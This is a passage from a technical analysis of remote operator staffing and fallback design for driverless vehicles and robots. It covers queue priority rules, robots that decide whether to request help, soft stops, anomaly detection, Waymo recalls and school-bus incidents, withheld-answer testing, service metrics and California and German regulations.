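A computer can also recommend a robot without hiding the others. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues tried this in a maze game like the one described in the staffing section (*Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, 2011). Their model had four parts: how a robot's condition changes while the operator helps it, how it changes without help, how long the operator takes to choose the next robot, and which robot the operator chooses.

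Researchers fitted the model to data from 16 players and had a computer search for a better way to choose which waiting robot to answer first. The computer could rank four kinds of waiting robot in 24 different orders and change the ranking every minute, so an eight-minute game had about 110 billion possible plans. In the last three minutes, the plan it found gave low priority to sending more robots into the maze. The model predicted that with this plan, teams of eight robots would score nearly three points more and lose fewer than half as many robots.

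Twelve new players then tried three versions of the game. In one they chose robots freely, in another they chose with the recommended robots highlighted, and in the third they pressed a button and got whichever robot the computer selected. Scores were lowest when the computer selected the robot, though the differences were not statistically significant. Each interaction in that version took 1.6 seconds longer than with free choice, apparently because players had to work out what the selected robot was doing. After the researchers put these longer times into the model, its predictions matched the results.

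Small changes can make a calculated order wrong. The original forecast failed because a computer upgrade made the mouse wheel more sensitive, which cut the time for one task from 20 seconds to 15. Eight of the twelve players liked the highlighted recommendations best, and eight liked automatic selection least, even though players reported a lower workload with it.

Together, these experiments support showing the whole queue with the most urgent request highlighted. Requests that must be opened within a few seconds are an exception, because an operator could take that long to read the list. A center could open those requests automatically on a free operator's screen.

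### Robots that decide whether to join the queue

A robot that could probably solve its problem alone may not need to join the queue at all. Raeissi and Farinelli (2018), in *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction*, start from a rule that Naor published in 1969. A customer joins a queue only if

value of being served ≥ number already there × cost of waiting per minute × average handling time

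If a robot gains 10 points from help and loses 1 point for each minute it waits, and each request takes 4 minutes, the robot joins the queue behind two others but not behind three. This rule leaves out what happens if the robot carries on alone and fails.

Raeissi and Farinelli had five simulated boats learn by trial and error when to queue for human help. The boats visited 30 locations to monitor water and sometimes ran into trouble. Without help, a boat failed 90 percent of the time with a low battery, 40 percent in a dangerous area and 20 percent when it risked losing its connection. During training, a boat that joined the queue earned a smaller reward when more boats were waiting. A boat that carried on alone earned a small reward if it succeeded and a penalty if it failed.

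The trained boats spent up to 68 percent less time idle than boats that always joined a first-come, first-served queue, even though some of them failed. Boats that were given the queue's length waited 40 percent less on average than boats that were not.

The saving was large partly because problems arose almost as fast as the operator could solve them, so the queue grew long when every boat joined it. Failure also caused only delay. A robot should not learn to skip the queue when a wrong guess could kill someone, such as when it needs to know whether a rail crossing is clear.

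Software agents can combine the two options by asking a question and withdrawing it if they find the answer first. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several AI agents that share one human. In one calculation, allowing withdrawal raised from 50 to 75 percent the chance that the human had to answer, but slightly lowered the total cost because the agent asked earlier and finished sooner. A center that judges its robots only by how rarely they ask would miss such a benefit.

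Wang and colleagues also prove that no method of scoring each agent separately always puts the right question first. In their example, agent A is the most urgent but has a 75 percent chance of finding its own answer, agent B has a 10 percent chance and agent C has none. If only A and B are waiting, the human should answer A first. If C is also waiting, the human should answer B first while A searches, because A will probably find its own answer and leave the human free to help C.

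The proposed method estimates how much each pair of agents would delay each other. In 864 synthetic cases, its total penalty was on average within 0.07 percent of the lowest possible, and 18 to 31 percent lower than that of three common rules for deciding when to ask. But in this model, delay adds a steady penalty and never causes a sudden disaster. For example, if robot A were stuck on a rail crossing, a 75 percent chance of freeing itself would be a poor reason to answer B first.

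### Recent tests of advice and urgency scores

*Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2025) tested a ranked list of suggestions in a simulated search and rescue mission. Teams performed significantly better with the list, which the operator could ignore. An earlier project, *Human-Multi-Robot Team Collaboration using Advising*, also found an improvement in tests with more than 100 operators of ground robots.

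In a preliminary test, Barr and colleagues put the advice and the drones' alerts in separate tabs, and operators who felt pressed to answer the alerts often missed the advice. The final version showed both in one list, in different colors. If a drone's detection of a person was uncertain, the drone kept scanning and dropped the alert if its confidence didn't rise.

*FleetAgent* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to score how urgently each driverless vehicle needs an operator, from 0 to 10. In about 12 percent of test cases, the score was either lower than the one human reviewers had approved or more than two points higher. The model took 4.4 seconds on average to respond, which would use up most of the five-second queue wait calculated earlier for a moving robot. Peng and colleagues tested the model on recorded scenes, without operators.

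A center may also have to decide which operator should take a request. In the user study from *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026), a remote operator and a person on site shared the work of fixing a nursing robot's failures. The software updated its estimate of each person's abilities after every repair.

### What a priority queue costs

Sorting by urgency relies on information that may be wrong. FleetAgent uses the vehicle's own list of nearby objects, so if the vehicle has failed to detect an approaching ambulance, the score will not reflect it. FleetAgent's scale also gives a 5 to behavior that is safe but inefficient, and a taxi parked across an ambulance entrance might get that score. A center can reduce this risk by setting a minimum urgency for places such as rail crossings and fire stations, whatever the robot reports.

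Giving some robots priority makes the others wait longer. Suppose one operator receives 0.8 requests a minute, handling takes one minute on average, and handling times vary as Erlang C assumes. If the operator answers requests in the order they arrive, the average wait is 4 minutes. If three-quarters of the requests are urgent and always go first, the urgent ones wait 2 minutes on average and the rest wait 10. If urgent requests alone kept the operator fully busy, the others might never get an answer. Sorting by time remaining helps prevent this, because a parked robot moves up the queue as its limit approaches.

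Switching also takes time, because an operator who abandons a half-finished request has to understand the new scene and later understand the old one again. A sensible rule is to interrupt only if the current robot can safely wait and the new one can't wait until the current request is finished. If the operator needs another 40 seconds to finish, a new request with 30 seconds left may justify an interruption, but one with 60 seconds left does not.

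Someone also has to watch the queue. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) cites an argument that one person cannot help a single vehicle and oversee the whole fleet at the same time, and it assigns the two jobs to different people. This matters most for orders from operators, such as moving a taxi for firefighters. Rudin and colleagues note that these orders tend to fall outside the normal queue, so a list of robots' requests may not show the most urgent job in the center.

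### When every robot is urgent

If all the requests in the one-operator example above were urgent, giving them priority would not change their average wait of 4 minutes. Colley and colleagues found that participants were more satisfied with two simultaneous requests than with one. They concluded that the limit on simultaneous requests depends more on how long vehicles can go without attention and how many missed requests are acceptable.

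Sorting the queue by handling time plus time left also shows whether one operator can meet every limit. If any request would still be late, the center needs another operator, or the robots need a safer way to wait.

Until one of these is available, someone has to decide which time limit to break. Suppose a robot on a rail crossing needs help within 10 seconds to avoid being hit by a train, and helping it will occupy the operator for 4 minutes. Three other robots are blocking traffic lanes, have 1, 2 and 3 minutes left, and need a minute of help each. Answering the robot on the crossing first makes the other three late, while answering it last makes only that one late. A center that only tried to minimize the number of late requests would therefore answer it last and let the train hit it. To prevent this, the center's rules should rank the possible harms in advance, so that the operator doesn't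 have to rank them in 10 seconds.

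## Improving the fallback instead of adding operators

If some request would be answered late whatever order operators follow, a center can improve the robot's fallback instead of hiring another operator. The robot could ask for help earlier, stop more safely, keep an escape route open while it waits, get help from nearby vehicles, or manage without an answer. All of these changes cost money, and some create extra requests or new dangers that hiring would not.

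### Asking earlier

The moving robot in the earlier examples asks for help 30 seconds before it reaches a closed lane, so its request can wait only 5 seconds. If it asked 20 seconds sooner, the request could wait 25. By the Erlang C formula, 300 such robots would then need 12 operators instead of 14.

But predictions made further ahead are less reliable, so the robot will also ask about problems that never arise. If asking earlier increased the number of requests by 40 percent, the center would need 14 operators again.

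Aviation researchers faced the same trade-off when they tested an autopilot display that warns of conflicts with other aircraft. Rudin and colleagues report that early warnings risked too many false alarms, while late ones led to inefficient maneuvers. Simulations of European airspace suggested 8 minutes of warning as a compromise. The pilots described earlier considered 6 minutes too short, although it was enough to resolve every conflict in the simulator. Controllers in the busiest parts of Europe routinely give pilots less than 5 minutes, with no reports of discomfort or accidents. Operators may likewise ask for more warning than they need, so a center should choose the warning time by counting late answers and false alarms.

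A map can give operators some early warning without any prediction. Rudin and colleagues suggest recording where vehicles have run into trouble and prompting an operator when another vehicle approaches the same place. The operator can then study the scene before the vehicle requests help, or the routing software can avoid the place altogether. But if 60 vehicles an hour pass a troublesome junction and an operator watches each for 30 seconds, that junction takes up half of one operator's time.

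#### Answers stored in advance

Hampshire and colleagues propose that vehicles collect human answers in advance, which is the kind of scheme the batch-staffing method was designed for. Each vehicle's software continuously estimates how likely the vehicle is to need help 10 to 30 seconds later. If the likelihood passes a threshold, the vehicle sends its data to a control center, where a computer generates several ways the scene could develop. Several people in driving simulators respond to these scenarios, and the vehicle stores their responses. Hampshire and colleagues expect the exchange to take five seconds or less.

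An ordinary request for help is useless in a sudden emergency because the remote driver has to wait for the video, understand it and react. The vehicle can apply a stored answer almost instantly because it is already on board.

Hampshire and colleagues illustrate the need with the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test vehicle hit in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The vehicle's laser sensor detected her 6 seconds before the impact, from about 378 feet away, but the software did not determine that emergency braking was needed until 1.3 seconds before. They argue that remote drivers could have used the 4.7 seconds in between.

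The example doesn't support the proposal very well. An exchange that takes up to five seconds might not have finished in 4.7 seconds, and the prediction would have had to begin at least 10 seconds ahead, before the sensor had detected anyone. Slowing down for an object the software couldn't identify would have been a simpler fallback that needed no operator.

The scheme also remains a proposal. Its fastest response times come from laboratory tasks that Hampshire and colleagues describe as simple and fully controlled, and a situation on the road can develop in far more ways than a few people can rehearse. The scheme needs more staff, too. If five people each spend a minute on a prediction for one vehicle, they use five minutes of operator time, even if the predicted problem never occurs.

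### Slowing down, then pulling over

In the "soft stop" described earlier, a truck slows gradually and pulls over if no one answers. Suppose a truck traveling at 65 miles per hour detects an unknown object 1,000 feet ahead.

| How hard the truck brakes | Time before it reaches the object or stops | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 10.5 seconds | Reaches the object at 65 mph |
| 3 feet per second squared | 13 seconds | Reaches the object at 38 mph |
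| 5 feet per second squared | 19 seconds | Stops about 90 feet short |

If an operator needs 15 seconds to decide and the truck needs 5 to respond, the response would come too late in every row, even with no queue. Slowing down gives the operator only a few more seconds to answer. Its greater benefit is that the truck is soon going slowly enough to pull onto a shoulder if nobody replies.

The slower truck is also a hazard. It travels at 38 miles per hour, 27 slower than the traffic behind it, so a car 400 feet back reaches it in about 10 seconds unless the driver brakes or changes lanes. A soft stop therefore suits a road with a shoulder and a clear view better than a curve or a tunnel.

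The last step of a soft stop should also be automatic, with a deadline that leaves enough distance to complete it. In May 2026, Waymo filed a recall for cars that, on faster roads, "may slow but not stop" when they detected a flooded lane they might not be able to cross (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026)). Slowing down alone does not keep a car out of deep water.

Rudin and colleagues suggest the soft stop but report no trial of it. They add that the operator's screen has to show clearly whether the vehicle can accept guidance, is acting on it, or cannot safely carry it out. This matters more for a moving truck than for a parked taxi, because an operator might otherwise send "keep left" just as the truck starts to pull over to the right.

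### Keeping an escape open while waiting

A robot can also choose its movements so that it still has a safe option when a late answer arrives. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a system that does this while waiting for a language model to decide what to do. The language model replaces the operator here, but the planning problem is similar.

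AESOP first has to notice that something is unusual. It converts each observation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares this with lists stored from earlier, uneventful trips. The simplest version of the score is

anomaly score = −(similarity to the most similar stored observation)

A higher score means the scene is less like anything the robot has seen before. If the score passes a threshold, AESOP sends a description of the scene to a larger language model, which decides whether the robot can carry on or should make one of several safe maneuvers, such as landing in a field.

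Meanwhile, planning relies on the assumption that the answer will arrive within a fixed number of time steps. Throughout that period, the planner allows only movements that keep both the original plan and every safe maneuver possible. Each maneuver ends in a control invariant set, a group of states in which the robot can remain for as long as necessary. The robot can therefore still reach fallbacks that have no time to harm, meaning no point at which waiting becomes dangerous.

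Suppose a delivery drone finds something burning on its landing pad. It can fly to a field, return to base or, if the fire turns out to be harmless, land as planned. It has 5 minutes of charge above its landing reserve and the flight home takes 3, so it can keep all three choices open for 2 minutes. If an operator can take up to 3 minutes to answer, the planner can't guarantee the flight home, and the drone has to drop that choice or set off before it hears back.

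Sinha and colleagues tested AESOP on small drones, in simulation and in real flights, and on recreations of real driverless-car failures in a driving simulator. A detector built on a fairly small language model identified anomalies better than GPT-4 reasoning step by step. It ran 20 times a second on an onboard computer, 357 times faster than querying GPT-4 over the internet. These figures imply that a query took up to about 18 seconds, during which a drone flying at 10 meters per second covers 180 meters. The language model in FleetAgent, tested in 2026, needed 4.4 seconds, during which the same drone would cover 44 meters. Faster models make it easier to keep an escape open, because the planner has to guarantee it for less time.

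A human operator's delay is harder to plan around than a model's. Sinha and colleagues limit the model's delay by giving it a strict template for its answer, but a request to a person may wait behind ten others. A center could use its maximum response time as the planning period and have the robot commit to a safe maneuver when that time runs out. A guaranteed maximum of two minutes may be easy for a slow sidewalk robot to plan around but impossible for a car on a freeway.

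False alarms could also overwhelm operators. The researchers set the threshold so that a chosen share of ordinary observations falls below it. Even if that share were 99.9 percent, a detector that checks 20 times a second would raise about 72 false alarms an hour. Many would probably come in clusters, because consecutive frames look alike. But if each alarm took a person one minute, a single robot would need more than one operator. The language model is useful partly because it can dismiss harmless surprises before a person has to review them.

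### Help from nearby vehicles

Other vehicles can sometimes remove the danger that makes a robot need supervision. Hickert, Li and Wu (2021), in *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*, studied driverless cars that merge onto a highway shared with human drivers. In their model, a remote human takes control of the merging car whenever it and a car on the highway could both reach the merge point within a set time. They set this time at 5 to 8 seconds because people in an earlier study needed that long to take over a vehicle safely.

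The model assumes the worst about human drivers. Suppose a highway car is traveling at 24 meters per second and could accelerate by 3 meters per second every second. It could cover up to 288 meters in 8 seconds. If the merging car could also reach the merge point in that time, a human has to take over as soon as the highway car is within 288 meters of that point.

If the highway car is also driverless and shares its plan to hold its speed, the merging car can calculate that the highway car will cover only 192 meters. The human can then take control 4 seconds later and has less work to do. If the highway car also adjusts its speed to make room, the merging car may not need a human at all.

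Hickert and colleagues found that sharing plans reduced the supervision required roughly linearly, while active cooperation reduced it by orders of magnitude. The number of supervisors needed per driverless car also fell as the share of driverless cars on the road rose, because more of them could make room. The analysis covers targets as strict as having enough supervisors 99.9999 percent of the time. Hickert and colleagues conclude that preventing the need for supervision is more effective than adding supervisors.

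That conclusion comes from a mathematical analysis of a single-lane ring road. In the paper, "safety" means the level that an attentive human driver achieves, and the analysis assumes that the remote human can drive that well. The benefit is smallest at the start, when a company has few cars and those cars have hardly any neighbors that can cooperate. Competing companies would need to agree on a common way for their cars to exchange plans, and the cars would need protection against false plans.

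Robots that meet the same obstacle could also cooperate to send fewer requests. If five robotaxis reach a closed street within ten minutes, the first could share its operator's answer with the other four, so the center would handle one request instead of five. But a wrong answer would also reach all five, so the answer should expire quickly and apply only where the cars see the same thing.

### Managing without an answer

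After the San Francisco blackout, Waymo chose to have its cars request human help less often. The company announced updates that give cars data on regional power outages so that they can cross intersections with dark traffic lights "more decisively".

Improving the fallback can save far more work than answering faster. In the earlier example, 800 cars in a blacked-out area kept 40 operators busy with traffic lights alone. A car that doesn't need confirmation also can't block others while it waits in a slow queue for an operator.

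The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, which gives some reason for confidence. But Waymo didn't report in its announcement how many of those crossings an operator had confirmed, or how often an operator told a car to stay put. The second number matters more, because it shows how often the checks prevented a wrong crossing. Suppose a company reviews 1,000 confirmation requests and finds that the car's proposal was right every time. At the 95 percent confidence level, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, which would mean about 21 wrong decisions in 7,000 crossings.

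#### Cars that stopped waiting for a school bus

Designing a car to avoid obstructing other vehicles can make it move when it should wait, as happened with Waymo's cars and school buses. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or extending its stop arm. Waymo had also designed its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. After a software release in late summer 2025, some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they might be in its way and drove on while children could still be crossing.

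According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the release had changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the problem and no collisions. It recalled 3,067 vehicles, and the fix was new software that prioritizes staying stopped for the bus over getting out of the way.

Asking a human did not reliably prevent the same outcome. On the morning of January 12, 2026, after that fix, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a bus that was picking up students. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, says the car sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed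 the bus, four of them before the agent answered, and nobody crashed.

The car's fallback was right and the operator's answer was wrong. Standing still would have delayed a few people until the students had boarded. A center that judged its operators only by response time would have recorded the exchange as a success. For questions like this one, engineers could require a second operator to agree before the car moves. That doubles the handling time for those requests, and the second operator may misread the video in the same way, but the extra wait does little harm when the car is already in a safe place.

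In November 2026 the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the school bus fix was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every affected vehicle.

#### The November 2026 recalls

Later that month Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where people direct traffic by hand. Both involve cars that kept going when they should have stopped or stayed out. Reports do not connect either recall to the update for dark signals.

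Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes in eight incidents between October 1 and November 6, and in three more on November 9, without collisions or injuries (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The last three happened days after a software update meant to reduce such entries (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). In another incident, a car tried to get past police who were weaving across the freeway to slow traffic. Hogan notes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that a human driver who had never seen this maneuver would probably slow down and stay behind the police.

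An earlier recall, in July, had a cause similar to that of the school bus case. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes cars that drove into freeway construction zones at speed, partly because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

Waymo is keeping its cars off freeways while it works on a remedy. Keeping robots away from places where they can neither wait nor proceed safely is one way to improve the fallback, and it can take effect within days. The company loses rides that need a freeway, and some others take longer routes.

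The second recall followed a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions at an intersection, but something then briefly blocked the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo finished updating its software on November 6. Police often direct traffic by hand when the lights are out, so a car that no longer asks for confirmation at a dark intersection has to recognize the officer by itself and remember the officer's last signal if a bus drives between them.

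A sensible rule is to let a robot act without an answer only where a wrong move would do little more harm than a longer wait. This may allow a car to creep past a double-parked van at walking pace, but it does not allow it to pass a school bus.

### When a later instruction works better

Robots sometimes do better if their operator lets them settle before sending another command. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) call this "neglect benevolence" in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*.

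In one study, 21 people steered a simulated swarm of 40 robots toward hidden targets. Each robot misread the direction it received by a random amount, then reduced the error by averaging its direction with its neighbors' every two seconds. Each new command brought the errors back, so frequent commands tended to scatter the swarm.

| | No delay | 10-second delay each way | Same delay, with predicted positions on screen |
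|---|---|---|---|
| Direction commands sent | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |
| Targets found, out of 40 | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |

With a delay, people sent fewer commands and the swarm held together better, but they found significantly fewer targets, which was the result that mattered most. When the screen showed where the robots would be by the time a command took effect, the number of targets found no longer differed significantly from the number found without a delay.

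The benefit comes from spacing out instructions, so it doesn't justify leaving a robot in the queue. An operator who has told a robotaxi to edge around a van should let it finish before correcting it, and can handle another request in the meantime. The display is equally useful because it made up for much of the delay without a faster network or more staff.

### Comparing the cost with more operators

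The savings depend heavily on whether a change makes waiting safer or requests rarer. The table uses the request rate, handling time, target for late requests and occupancy cap from the staffing calculations above. The first change extends the longest acceptable queue wait from 5 seconds to 2 minutes. The second keeps the 2-minute limit and halves the number of requests.

| Robots | Operators on duty if waits can be longer | Operators on duty if requests halve |
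|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 instead of 5 | 2 instead of 3 |
| 300 | 8 instead of 14 | 5 instead of 8 |
| 3,000 | 63 instead of 70 | 32 instead of 63 |

Making the wait safer reduces the number of operators needed by about two-fifths in the two smaller fleets but by only a tenth in the largest, where workload already determines the number. Halving the requests reduces the largest fleet's need by 31 operators. A company as large as Waymo therefore has a strong financial reason to make its cars request help less often, even though that is the change that removes a human check.

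Each post takes 4.2 people to fill around the clock, so it costs 4.2 times as much as one operator. Suppose an operator costs $80,000 a year, and a fallback that extends the wait to two minutes costs $3 million to develop and $500,000 a year to maintain. For 300 robots, the fallback saves six posts, or about $2 million a year before maintenance, and pays for itself in two years. For 30 robots, it saves two posts and takes more than 17 years to pay for itself, so a small company would do better to hire people or buy the fallback from someone else.

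Customers would hardly notice the change. With eight operators for 300 robots, only about one request in six would have to wait, and the average wait across all requests would be about 3 seconds.

Robots that act without an answer also do some harm. Halving the requests from 300 robots removes about 1.3 million requests a year and saves three posts, or about $1 million, so each removed request saves about 77 cents. If a crash costs $1 million, one additional crash in every 1.3 million decisions made without an answer cancels the saving. Operators make mistakes too, so the company should count only the crashes that asking would have prevented. Even so, showing with 95 percent confidence that the crash rate is below that level would take nearly 4 million decisions without a crash, or about three years of this fleet's work.

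New software also takes time to reach the robots. Waymo's first known school bus incident of this kind was on September 22, 2025, and the company finished installing the fix on November 17, eight weeks later. While it waits for a fix, a center can add operators, run fewer robots, or keep them away from places where they cannot wait.

A tired operator gives a bad answer to one robot at a time, but a faulty fallback is present in every robot that runs the software. Each of the November recalls appears to cover Waymo's entire driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. A company that replaces operators with a better fallback should introduce it on a few robots first and keep the old staffing level until those robots have encountered the situations the fallback was built for.

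## Testing the limit and recognizing when it fails

A center can test a robot's fallback before a real blackout or road closure by having the robot ask for help and deliberately not answering. This test shows whether the planner's estimate of the time to harm was right.

### Withholding the answer

1. Choose a place where the robot might have to wait, such as a live lane, a doorway or a mock rail crossing, and give it a problem it can't solve alone.
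2. Let the robot send its request, keep the connection working, and leave the request unopened for 10 seconds.
3. Send the instruction that would have been right when the robot asked, and record what the robot does with it.
4. Repeat with delays of 1 minute and 10 minutes.
5. Run the test again and never answer. End it when the robot has reached a state it can hold for hours, or when a tester has to rescue it.

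The connection stays on so that the test doesn't trigger the fallback meant only for a lost signal, which needs separate runs. Step 3 includes a late instruction because it can itself be dangerous. If an operator approves a gap in traffic that closed nine minutes ago, the robot has to detect the change and reject the instruction.

Simulation makes it easy to repeat the test at different hours and in different traffic. After 30 runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 10 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. After 3,000, that upper limit falls to about 0.1 percent. But a simulator won't reveal an overheating motor or a gripper that slowly loses suction unless someone has modeled it, so the center should also run the test on a closed course, with dummies in place of people. The California DMV already requires companies to test driverless vehicles under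 controlled conditions, as close as practicable to the intended ones, before using public roads. Tests in which the robot gets no answer from a human would fit into that program. Some runs should put several robots at the same obstacle to see whether they trap one another.

The department's form for reporting immobilized vehicles makes a good record sheet. It records how many minutes the vehicle stood still, what anyone tried before moving it by hand, and how it left the lane. It also records whether the vehicle blocked an emergency vehicle or a fire station, interfered with an emergency scene, stood on rail tracks, or was within 50 meters of another immobilized vehicle from the same company. For robots other than cars, testers should add the remaining charge and what is supporting the robot and its load.

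Suppose a robotaxi stops at a dark traffic light, where the maximum response time is 2 minutes 20 seconds. The results below are invented.

| Answer withheld for | Where the car ends up | What it blocks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | At the stop line | Nobody | Pass |
| 1 minute | At the stop line | Two cars | Pass |
| 10 minutes | At the stop line, hazard lights on | The lane and a second robotaxi | Fail |
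| Indefinitely | At the stop line, until a tester drives it away | The lane and a second robotaxi | Fail |

Anyone who ended the test after a minute would have approved this car. If engineers then program it to pull over to the curb after 90 seconds without an answer, they need to repeat the test at all four delays, because the car might now park in front of a fire hydrant.

The whole set should also be repeated after every software change, even one that seems unrelated to waiting. The Waymo release that led cars to drive past school buses had changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior, and few people would have thought to retest a stationary car beside a bus. Rudin and colleagues recommend watching for unexpected setbacks after updates to both the vehicle's software and the operations center's.

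### What to measure in service

Tests cover only the situations somebody thought of, so a center also needs measurements from daily operation. Rudin and colleagues propose ten metrics, four of which relate most directly to waiting.

| Metric | What the center records | What a high figure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicle response time | How long each unplanned stop in the roadway lasts, until the vehicle moves or someone recovers it | Other road users are waiting too long |
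| Vehicle recovery events | Each time a local team has to go to a vehicle | Neither the fallback nor remote help is enough |
| Emergency responder disruptions | Each time a responder has to change route or work around a vehicle | Vehicles are stopping in the wrong places |
| Forced minimal risk maneuvers | Each time an operator orders a vehicle to make a safe stop | Vehicles are failing to recognize trouble themselves |

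Stopped vehicle response time covers the wait between a help request and its answer, plus the half minute a stuck car stands in the road before requesting help and the time it needs to get going afterwards. Stops for passengers, red lights and traffic jams don't count.

Forced maneuvers reveal vehicles that should have asked for help but didn't, which a log of requests can't show. They can also create a new wait. California requires remote assistants to be able to stop a vehicle in its current path and keep it there, but a vehicle stopped this way in a live lane urgently needs help again.

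The other metrics include collisions that closely follow remote assistance, repeated incidents from a known problem, and the time it takes to tell the fleet to avoid an area. Rudin and colleagues would divide the figures by miles driven, fleet size or the number of operators, since ten recoveries a week could be excellent for 3,000 vehicles and terrible for a fleet of 30.

#### Why the number of help requests is a poor safety score

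Rudin and colleagues reject counts of help requests as a measure of performance. In their example, a vehicle must cross a double yellow line to get around a blocked lane. One company has the vehicle request permission each time, while another has tested the maneuver extensively and lets the vehicle go ahead. The first company records far more requests, but the vehicles may be identical, every trip may end safely, and the first company's system may even be safer.

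This is a good reason not to rank companies by how rarely their robots request help, but counting requests is still necessary because the staffing calculations use the request rate.

### How a good average hides broken limits

Some regulators and companies count stops longer than two minutes. Rudin and colleagues prefer to report the whole distribution of times, which doesn't depend on one fixed threshold. Reports also have to break down these times by where the robots are waiting.

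| Where the robot waits | Requests | Maximum response time | Average response time | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked safely | 9,000 | 10 minutes 20 seconds | 30 seconds | 0 |
| Live lane | 990 | 2 minutes 20 seconds | 40 seconds | 0 |
| Rail crossing | 10 | 1 minute | 90 seconds | 8 |
| All requests | 10,000 | | 31 seconds | 8 |

The overall average response time is 31 seconds, and only 0.8 requests per 1,000 are late, so the center meets the target of 1 in 1,000 used in the staffing calculations. But eight of the ten robots on rail crossings got their answer too late. Moving those ten requests to the front of the queue would barely change the average.

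A center can't rely on service data alone for such a rare case. With ten crossing requests a week, it would need nearly six years without a late answer to show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers are late. Until then, it has to rely mostly on withheld-answer tests and on keeping robots off the rails.

### Warning signs

Long stops are the most obvious sign that a limit is failing. A center should investigate every stop that exceeds the limit for its location, even if nothing happened, because a robot that stops too long on train tracks may escape a collision only because no train was due.

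When bystanders call the police about a stopped robot, the company's own channels have failed. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a woman who sat behind two stationary Waymos through ten green lights before calling 911, and puts the standoff at 50 minutes. Ten cycles of a traffic light usually take less than half that, so the figure may be too high or include time after the call. Even 15 minutes would be several times the limit for a live lane in the examples above. A center can ask local dispatchers to pass on such calls, then compare their times with its own log to find stops it missed.

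Robots blocking other robots, like the two cars in that video, are a sign that the queue may soon grow as it did in the San Francisco blackout. The center should set a threshold for holding back robots before this happens. Setting it too low can cause problems. A draft California rule required companies to notify emergency officials of any event that affected "multiple" vehicles, and the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance, in *SB 1246* (2026), feared that reports of minor incidents would overload the officials. The final law refers to a "substantial number" of vehicles in one jurisdiction.

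Requests that expire unanswered need to be sorted by why they ended before they are counted. A request may be harmless if it ended because the robot found its own solution, but if the robot gave up and moved to its next fallback, the operator missed the limit. If the share of requests that robots resolve alone rises without a software update, operators may have become slower.

### What regulators require

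Most legal deadlines apply when police officers, firefighters or dispatchers are trying to reach a company. Very few limit how long an operator can take to answer the vehicle.

#### California's deadlines

California has the most detailed rules. The governor signed SB 1246, which adds to them, on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on July 1, 2028. GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) reproduces the law.

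| Requirement | Who is waiting | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the emergency telephone line or the voice link in the vehicle | Emergency officials | 30 seconds | July 2026 |
| Direct the fleet to leave or avoid an area | Emergency officials | 2 minutes | July 2026 |
| Respond to calls or incidents for which someone requests remote support | Apparently anyone, including the vehicle | "Immediately" | July 2028 |
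| Dispatch a technician to a vehicle that is blocking traffic or needs help on site | Emergency officials and other road users | "Immediately" | July 2028 |
| Stop obstructing an emergency operation | Emergency officials | 30 minutes after they request a technician, then a penalty of up to $10,000 per vehicle | July 2028 |

The requirement to respond "immediately" to requests for remote support comes closest to a response-time limit for vehicles, but the law doesn't define the word. No company could comply with its literal meaning. In the staffing calculations, 14 operators for 300 robots met even the five-second limit, but about five requests a day would still arrive while every operator was busy. A court or the department will have to decide how many seconds are acceptable, and the answer ought to depend on where the vehicle is waiting.

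The technician rules fill a gap. Before the law passed, companies had no duty to send anyone to a stalled vehicle, which could leave the work to local emergency crews (Conklin, 2026, *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*). By July 2028, the department must publish guidelines for technicians' arrival times that account for location, traffic and the possibility of several incidents at once. But the 30 minutes before the larger penalty start only when an official requests a technician, so a company whose car has already blocked an ambulance entrance for 20 minutes still has another 30 after the request.

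#### Where the vehicle may stop

The California DMV's definition of a minimal risk condition doesn't limit where the vehicle may stop or how long it may stay there. Companies that apply to test without a driver must explain how their vehicles reach this condition, what happens if they can't, and who deals with them afterwards. Results from withheld-answer tests would give the department firmer evidence than a description.

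Germany's Road Traffic Act, amended in 2021 to allow vehicles without a driver, comes closer to regulating the fallback. It defines the minimal risk condition as a standstill in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on. A remote "technical supervisor" must then, "without delay," contact the passengers and take the steps needed to protect traffic. That phrase doesn't give planners a number to use in a staffing formula.

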